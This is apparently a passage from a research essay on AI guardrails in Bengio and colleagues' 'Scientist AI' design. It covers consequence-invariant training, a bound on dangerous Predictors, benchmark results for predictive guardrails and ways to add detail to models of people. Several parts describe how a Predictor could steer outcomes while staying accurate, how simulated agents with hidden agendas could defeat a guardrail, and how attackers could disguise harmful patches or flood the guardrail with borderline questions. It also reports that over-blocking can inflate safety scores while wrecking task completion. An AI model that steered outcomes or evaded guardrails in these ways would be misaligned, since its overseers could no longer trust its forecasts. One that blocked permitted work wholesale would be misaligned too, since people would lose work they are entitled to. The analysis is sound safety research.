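| 5% | 3.1% | 3.5 |

A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the patch even if the Predictor gives a back door a very low probability. A coarse model of the author is enough here, as long as it includes the possibility that he wants to do harm.

This reply works for agents whose harm the theory correctly predicts, but not for Christiano's simulators, who try to make the predictor wrong at an important moment. A theory that contains them could assign a low probability to harm just before it happens. Bengio and colleagues expect a neutral prior to give little weight to theories that support such an elaborate plan. They also explicitly assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough, so their theorem doesn't support that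 claim.

### Training that ignores consequences

Even if the posterior is safe, the trained network only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "consequence invariance" for the rule that training must never reward answers for their effects. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its developers choose between versions using only scores on those records.

Accuracy alone doesn't prevent steering. In one example, a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The Predictor publishes the probability that it will go up, and any published probability between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. To steer the number to 5, the Predictor could publish 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above, and all its forecasts would be correct.

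The formal definition of consequence invariance excludes this Predictor by comparing the world with a mirror image in which up and down are swapped. Nothing in the past distinguishes the two, so an invariant Predictor must treat them alike, which means that if it publishes 75% at 3, it must publish 25% at −3. The Predictor steering towards 5 publishes 75% at both, so it isn't invariant. But a Predictor steering towards 0 would publish 25% at 3 and 75% at −3, which the definition allows. The protection is therefore strongest for goals that have many equally likely alternatives.

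Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, since individual networks will always make some lopsided errors. They admit that the symmetry is hard to verify from a network's answers, and they haven't fully worked out how it relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences. Fornasiere and colleagues would handle forecasts that influence events by training the system on "what if" questions about publishing different forecasts, but ensuring that the answers are accurate is still an open problem.

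Consequence invariance works the same way for coarse and detailed models because it concerns how training scores the Predictor's answers. A simulated burglar can still choose a window based on the consequences of that choice, as the real burglar does.

### The 2026 safety bound

Training could still produce a harmful Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with roughly equal training loss and prove that

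P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If one random Predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply the share by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

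The proof is only a few lines long because Bengio and colleagues assume that a finite C_bad exists. The argument depends mostly on their reasons for expecting C_bad and R_shell to be small. To illustrate why R_shell should be small, they imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need 100 dangerous replies per user, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10^−20,000. They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal that favours dangerous Predictors.

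The paper presents the chatbot calculation only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example is much less convincing if the errors aren't independent. A Predictor that models users as rational people who ignore bad advice could make all 10,000 errors because of that one assumption. If one Predictor in 1,000 makes the assumption, the dangerous share is about one in 1,000.

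Training might even make this assumption more common, because limited computing favours coarse models of people and errors about rare accidents add very little to the training loss. In the chemical plant, the true chance that both people skip a check is 1 in 10,000, and the coarse model's estimate is 1 in a million. This error adds only 0.0005 bits of log loss per check. Bengio and colleagues would give questions about harm a guaranteed share of the training, which should make such errors add more to the loss. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may be less rare than they estimate if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

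Detailed models can also have a common cause of error. If every simulated person uses the same model of attention, a flaw in that model affects all of them. If the posterior itself contains the flaw, the bound won't reveal it, because the bound measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities.

Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small. Besides the honest mistakes already mentioned, the argument doesn't cover misuse, questions designed to trick the Predictor, agents built on top of it or interactions between several Predictors. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the posterior towards harm.

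### Tests of predictive guardrails

Researchers have tested simpler guardrails, which use language models to forecast what an agent's action will lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast, and agents whose actions a guardrail could block. On office-style computer tasks, they scored safety and task completion from 0 to 100:

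| Agent | Safety without forecasts | Safety with optional forecasts | Safety with blocking | Completion without forecasts | Completion with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer on these tasks, but it used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, it raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33%, but lowered GLM's from 28% to 21%. The forecasting models often missed risky actions even when their overall accuracy was high, which was possible because most actions were safe. Several missed many more risky actions when they had to predict further ahead.

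Zhao and colleagues also reversed the forecasts for Qwen, so that the guardrail received warnings about safe actions and reassurance about risky ones. The safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. The guardrail was probably blocking so much that the agent had few chances to do anything unsafe. A good safety score therefore doesn't show that a guardrail can tell risky actions from safe ones.

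These experiments tested forecasts of what an agent's actions would lead to, and didn't separately measure errors in forecasting what people do. A guardrail that assumes everyone is careful could still get a good safety score by blocking many actions for other reasons. To detect this mistake, researchers would have to compare how often the guardrail predicts people will make errors with how often they do.

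### Which questions may users ask?

Fornasiere and colleagues would bar questions about how agents would behave and also restrict users of a public Scientist AI to "fact mode", the form that contextualisation reserves for facts. A second copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions and any others likely to cause significant harm.

The ban on asking about agents would stop someone from getting recipes from a simulated chemist or plans from a perfectly rational burglar. But many harmful questions don't mention an agent. The question "Which way of making LSD gives the highest yield?" has much the same answer as a question about what an expert chemist would do, so the harm filter would have to catch it.

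The ban would also block useful answers if the system applied it broadly. Fornasiere and colleagues want the Scientist AI to predict whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how drivers and companies respond. A workable rule would probably have to allow that question but block questions about what a particular company should do to avoid the policy. To answer the permitted question, the Predictor would still model the drivers and companies internally. The ban wouldn't prevent it from overestimating how carefully they act, or from simulating them in enough detail to raise moral concerns.

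## Can a world model add detail only when a question needs it?

A coarse model of a plant operator can hide a likely accident, while a detailed one takes far more computing and might contain somebody who can suffer. A world model could instead start with the coarse model and add detail only where the answer depends on it:

1. Answer the question with the coarsest model available.
2. Estimate how far off the answer could be.
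3. If the error could change the decision, find the variable in the agent model that contributes most to it.
4. Describe that variable in more detail and answer again.
5. Stop when the remaining error can't change the decision, or when more computing would cost more than it is worth.

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 10% chance of causing harm. An AI agent at a chemical plant proposes to fill a tank overnight. There is a 40% chance that the tank will start to overflow and set off an alarm. If that happens, chemicals will spill unless the operator responds.

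If the plant has a new alarm, a coarse model might include only the chance that she doesn't notice it, which is probably 5% but could be anywhere from 2.5% to 10%. The chance of a spill is then 0.4 × 5% = 2%, with a range of 1% to 4%. The whole range is below 10%, so the guardrail can allow the action without a more detailed model of her.

If the alarm is old, she might also notice it and assume it is a false alarm. Say the model gives this a 15% chance, with a range of 5% to 40%. The chance of a spill rises to 8%, with a range of 3% to 20%, and the guardrail can't tell which side of the threshold the right answer is on. To find out what to refine, the system varies one number at a time:

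| What varies | Chance that she doesn't respond | Chance of a spill |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she notices the alarm | 17.5–25% | 7–10% |
| Whether she assumes it is false | 10–45% | 4–18% |
| Both | 7.5–50% | 3–20% |

Her belief about the alarm matters more, so the system examines that more closely. Its data includes the alarm's log, which the quick estimate didn't use. If the log shows two false alarms in the past year, the chance that she ignores a real one might be 5% to 8%. The range for a spill then shrinks to between 3% and 7.2%, and the guardrail allows the action. If the alarm has gone off for no reason every night this week, the chance that she ignores a real one might be 30% to 60%. The range for a spill is then 13% to 28%, and the guardrail blocks the action. The system doesn't need to model how tired she is or what she remembers of the last spill in either case.

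Whether to refine the model depends on how much blocking the action would cost. Suppose refining costs $10 in computing and has a 60% chance of showing that a blocked action is safe. If blocking the action costs the plant $2,000, refining saves $1,200 on average, before the $10 cost. If blocking it costs $5, the guardrail should block it without refining, because refining would save only $3 on average.

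Bengio and colleagues call this kind of error "computational uncertainty" because more computing can reduce it without more data. If the plant kept no log, a more detailed model of the operator would still be a guess, and the system would have to average over what she might believe or ask somebody at the plant.

### Adding variables to a model of a mind

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated much of this procedure for questions about what people in stories and videos believe or want. Their system starts with a person's latest action and the few mental variables that the question seems to require. A language model suggests possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. The system then scores its model of the person:

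score = −(uncertainty of the answer in nats) − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

The model passes if it scores at least −0.693, the score of a coin toss with no hidden variables. Otherwise, the system adds whichever variable raises the score most, such as a goal or a belief. If the score is still too low, the system includes an earlier action.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The initial model includes the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes, but not what she does. It gives a 50% probability that she believes they are fresh and scores −0.733, just too low for the system to stop. Adding her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet raises the probability to 97% and the score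 to −0.195, so the system stops adding detail.

Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM with versions that always used a fixed amount of detail. These are the averages over five sets of test questions, from February 2025:

| Version | Correct answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Latest action only | 68.7% | 7,200 |
| The same mental variables for every question | 72.0% | 15,000 |
| No variables added after the start | 76.9% | 11,000 |
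| Every action from the start | 78.0% | 21,600 |
| Detail added as needed | 80.9% | 11,300 |

Including every action nearly doubled the computation required and made the answers slightly worse, possibly because irrelevant actions were distracting. All five versions used GPT-4o, which scored 63.4% on its own. Current language models are much stronger, so AutoToM's lead over a plain language model may have shrunk, but the comparison between versions doesn't depend on that lead.

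AutoToM's rule for stopping would not suit a guardrail, because it depends on how uncertain the answer is and not on what the answer is for. A 50% chance of harm is as uncertain as an answer can be, but it is so far above the guardrail's threshold that the model needs no more detail. The 8% chance of a spill has an entropy of only 0.28 nats, so it counts as fairly certain, even though it left the decision open. The rule is also easy to satisfy. With two possible answers and two hidden variables, a model passes if it gives either answer a probability of at least 65%. If Kavya's initial model had given the wrong answer that probability, AutoToM would have accepted it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes fails to identify a relevant variable.

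### Changing models after a surprise

Prediction errors can also show that a model needs changing. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) takes its title from Simon's word for settling for an option that is good enough. Pöppel and Kopp recorded 687 walks through small mazes by online participants looking for an exit. Each participant was given six mazes, two in each of three conditions, with the conditions in random order. Participants saw either the whole maze and their exit, the whole maze and four exits without knowing which was theirs, or their exit but only the part of the maze around them.

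Pöppel and Kopp wrote a simple model for each of these situations, and a full model that covers all the possible beliefs together. Their switching model starts by assuming that the walker knows everything the observer knows. It adds up the log loss on the walker's moves, and when the total passes 20, it compares the simple models and uses the one that best explains the walk so far. Each comparison raises the threshold by half, so that the model doesn't keep repeating it.

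| Model | Average log loss per walk | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Walker knows everything | 47.8 | 1.2 ms |
| Walker knows the maze but not which exit | 49.0 | 1.5 ms |
| Walker knows the exit but not the maze | 45.6 | 1.4 ms |
| Full model | 43.7 | 33.2 ms |
| Switching model | 34.2 | 2.6 ms |

Switching was about 13 times faster than using the full model. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain. Its score for a walk equals the score of the simple model it ends up with, so it seems to include predictions of moves it had already been given before it switched.

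The full model was also weaker than it needed to be. When participants knew everything, its log loss was 29.1, compared with 13.8 for the model that assumed they did. An ordinary Bayesian average over the full model's 48 combinations of beliefs would have had a log loss at most ln 48, or about 3.9, above that simpler model's. But the full model didn't use a participant's route to infer where they thought each exit was. Pöppel and Kopp attribute the gap to the full model's flexibility, but a better way of updating might have removed much of it.

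A guardrail can't always wait for surprising behavior before adding detail to its model of a person. In one example, the switching model changed its assumption at the walker's 34th move. An operator who ignores an alarm may have behaved quite predictably until then, so the system has to model her beliefs before the tank overflows.

### Building a model for one question

AutoToM chooses from 30 combinations of variables for each action, and none of them includes tiredness or an injury. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) let a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, invent the variables. It reads a description of a sports event, lists what might matter and how, and writes a small probabilistic program. Bayesian inference in the program then answers questions such as who is stronger and who will win the next match. When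 the description mentioned that an athlete had taken an energy drink, one program multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3.

Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with those of people who had read the same descriptions. The programs' answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. Llama's answers matched people's less well when it didn't write a program, especially when the descriptions contained unexpected details that other participants had made up. It sometimes changed its answers too much after a surprise, for example by reversing its answer about which of two runners was faster after a single race.

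The programs still left things out. Llama often failed to express that a pulled shoulder weakens an athlete only in later matches, until the researchers gave it an example of how to order events. Its programs were also too similar to one another. If every program omits the same variable, their agreement isn't evidence that the variable doesn't matter. The system checked that the finished program ran, but it didn't add variables in response to the answers.

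People seem to simplify in a similar way when they plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues asked participants to find routes through mazes with several obstacles. According to their theory, people keep an obstacle in mind only if it improves the plan enough to justify the effort. Participants were more aware of the obstacles the theory predicted they would keep in mind than of the others. A world model that predicts what a person in the maze will do could also leave out the other obstacles, and its predictions might be better without them.

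However, choosing what to leave out can take more work than it saves. Finding the best simplification by brute force means making a plan for each candidate and testing that plan in the full maze. With seven obstacles, there are 2⁷ = 128 candidates. A practical system needs a quick way to guess which details matter, and the guess will sometimes be wrong.

### Keeping the levels consistent

A system that switches between coarse and detailed models needs some assurance that both describe the same person. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) gives a formal condition for this, which requires a translation from detailed states to coarse ones. If the models are consistent, changing something in the detailed model and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change first and working out the result in the coarse model.

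Suppose the coarse model contains the variable "she believes the alarm is reliable" and predicts that she will respond 90% of the time when it is true. In the detailed model, she responds 70% of the time if she formed this belief by reading an email about a repair, and 95% of the time if she formed it by watching an engineer replace the sensor. The coarse variable covers both cases, so no single prediction can be right for both. The world model can split the variable in two, or keep the 90% and record that it may be off by 20 percentage points.

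The procedure needs that error in its second step. Finding it requires running the detailed model at least a few times, but the result can then be reused for many similar operators. Knowing which model is more reliable in a given case also avoids the poor averages that worried Hutter, such as an average of the two models when only the detailed one included the moved umbrella.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues turned the condition into a test for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The test uses activation patching, as in the study of Leela's look-ahead. Researchers patch the activations that supposedly represent a coarse variable and check whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts. Such a test could show whether a Predictor bases its forecast on the operator's belief about the alarm or on something else, such as the time of night.

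### What the coarse model leaves out

Program verifiers have refined coarse models automatically since around 2000, when Edmund Clarke and colleagues published a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A verifier replaces a program with a cruder version that can do everything the program can do, and possibly more. If the crude version can't reach an error, neither can the program. If the crude version can reach one, the verifier checks whether the real program could follow the same steps. If it could, the verifier has found a bug. Otherwise, the verifier adds a distinction to the crude version that rules those steps out, and checks again.

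The method is safe because the crude version never leaves out anything the program might do, but coarse agent models usually leave out much of what an agent might do. Suppose the system uses the model for the new alarm at the plant that has the old alarm. The model doesn't allow for an operator who hears the alarm and ignores it, so it gives a 2% chance of a spill, with a range of 1% to 4%. The range is narrow because it reflects only uncertainty about variables in the model. The guardrail allows the action without refining the model, although a slightly richer model would have given 8%, with a range of 3% to 20%.

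A guardrail could start, as the verifiers do, by assuming that the operator might do anything. If the tank had only a 5% chance of overflowing, the chance of a spill couldn't exceed 5%, so the guardrail wouldn't need a model of her. If the tank had a 40% chance of overflowing, the guardrail would have to add assumptions about her, each backed by evidence, until the upper limit on the chance of a spill fell below 10%. This works well when machines limit the damage that people can do. But somebody could respond disastrously to almost any email or news report, so for many actions the upper limit would start close to 100%.

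Spot-checking a random sample of answers with detailed models takes less computation than checking them all. Suppose the system has answered 10,000 questions with coarse models and repeats a random 100 of them with detailed ones. If three decisions change, about 300 of the 10,000 are probably wrong. If none changes, 200 could still easily be wrong. Spot checks therefore find common omissions but can miss rare ones, and they can't detect an omission that the detailed model shares.

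### Attackers and high stakes

An attacker could exploit the rule for adding detail by making every question look borderline. Suppose a coarse answer takes one second and refining it takes another 1,000. If 1% of questions need refinement, the average is 11 seconds. If every question does, the average is 1,001 seconds, about 90 times as long. The guardrail can limit the computing available to each agent and block whatever remains undecided. This prevents harm, but it lets a malicious agent hold up useful work if other agents share its limit.

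An attack that avoids refinement may be more dangerous. If a harmful software patch looks ordinary, it gets a low estimate of harm with a narrow range, so the system adds no more detail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using extra computing as a defence. When a question seems designed to exploit a weakness in the network, the system could reject it, or generate explanations and artificial examples to correct the estimate on the spot. This helps only if the question shows signs of an attack.

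High stakes justify more computing, and so more detailed agents. If a spill would cost $50 million, reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $500,000, which pays for a lot of simulation. But the guardrail would then run its most detailed agents on the questions where a simulated agent with a hidden agenda could do the most damage. It could instead cap the detail and block any action it still can't decide on, though this would block some valuable actions.

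High stakes also call for a lower threshold. For a disaster, the limit might be 0.01% instead of 10%. If the estimated risk is then 2%, with a range of 1% to 4%, the guardrail should clearly block the action without more detail. But an estimate of 0.005% with a range of 0.001% to 0.03% needs refinement because the range spans the limit, and the answer depends on rare lapses, for which there is little data at any level of detail.

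### The Explainer as a source of detail

The Scientist AI's design already has parts that could do some of this. The Predictor's direct answer can serve as the coarse estimate, and the Explainer can add detail by proposing relevant statements. For the old alarm, it might propose "the operator thinks this alarm is unreliable". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 25%, and gives a spill a probability of 20% if the statement is true and 4% if it is false. The weighted average is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%, the same as the direct estimate. An engineer can now also see which belief the risk depends on and check the log.

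In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested training the system to look for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of its answer to a given question. This is close to refining the most important variable first. They also wanted users to be able to request increasingly detailed explanations of any part of an answer. Because the Explainer adds statements rather than simulated neurons, the model of the operator could grow considerably and still be readable.

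The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues shows how to use a threshold when the Predictor is only approximately right. If its estimate is within δ of the posterior, any estimate below 10% − δ means that the posterior is below 10%. With a δ of 3 percentage points, the guardrail could allow an action with an estimate of 2% but not one with an estimate of 8%. But they leave measuring this error to future work, and without that measurement the system can't determine which answers to refine. They also don't specify when a question should go to the Explainer or how many statements are enough.

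The design has no safeguard against leaving out what matters about a person. Whenever a record asserts a claim, the Explainer must consider whether the claim is true, but no similar rule makes it consider whether the operator trusts her alarm. For questions about harm, LawZero could add a rule requiring the Explainer to always consider what each person responsible for preventing the harm knows and how that person might fail to act.
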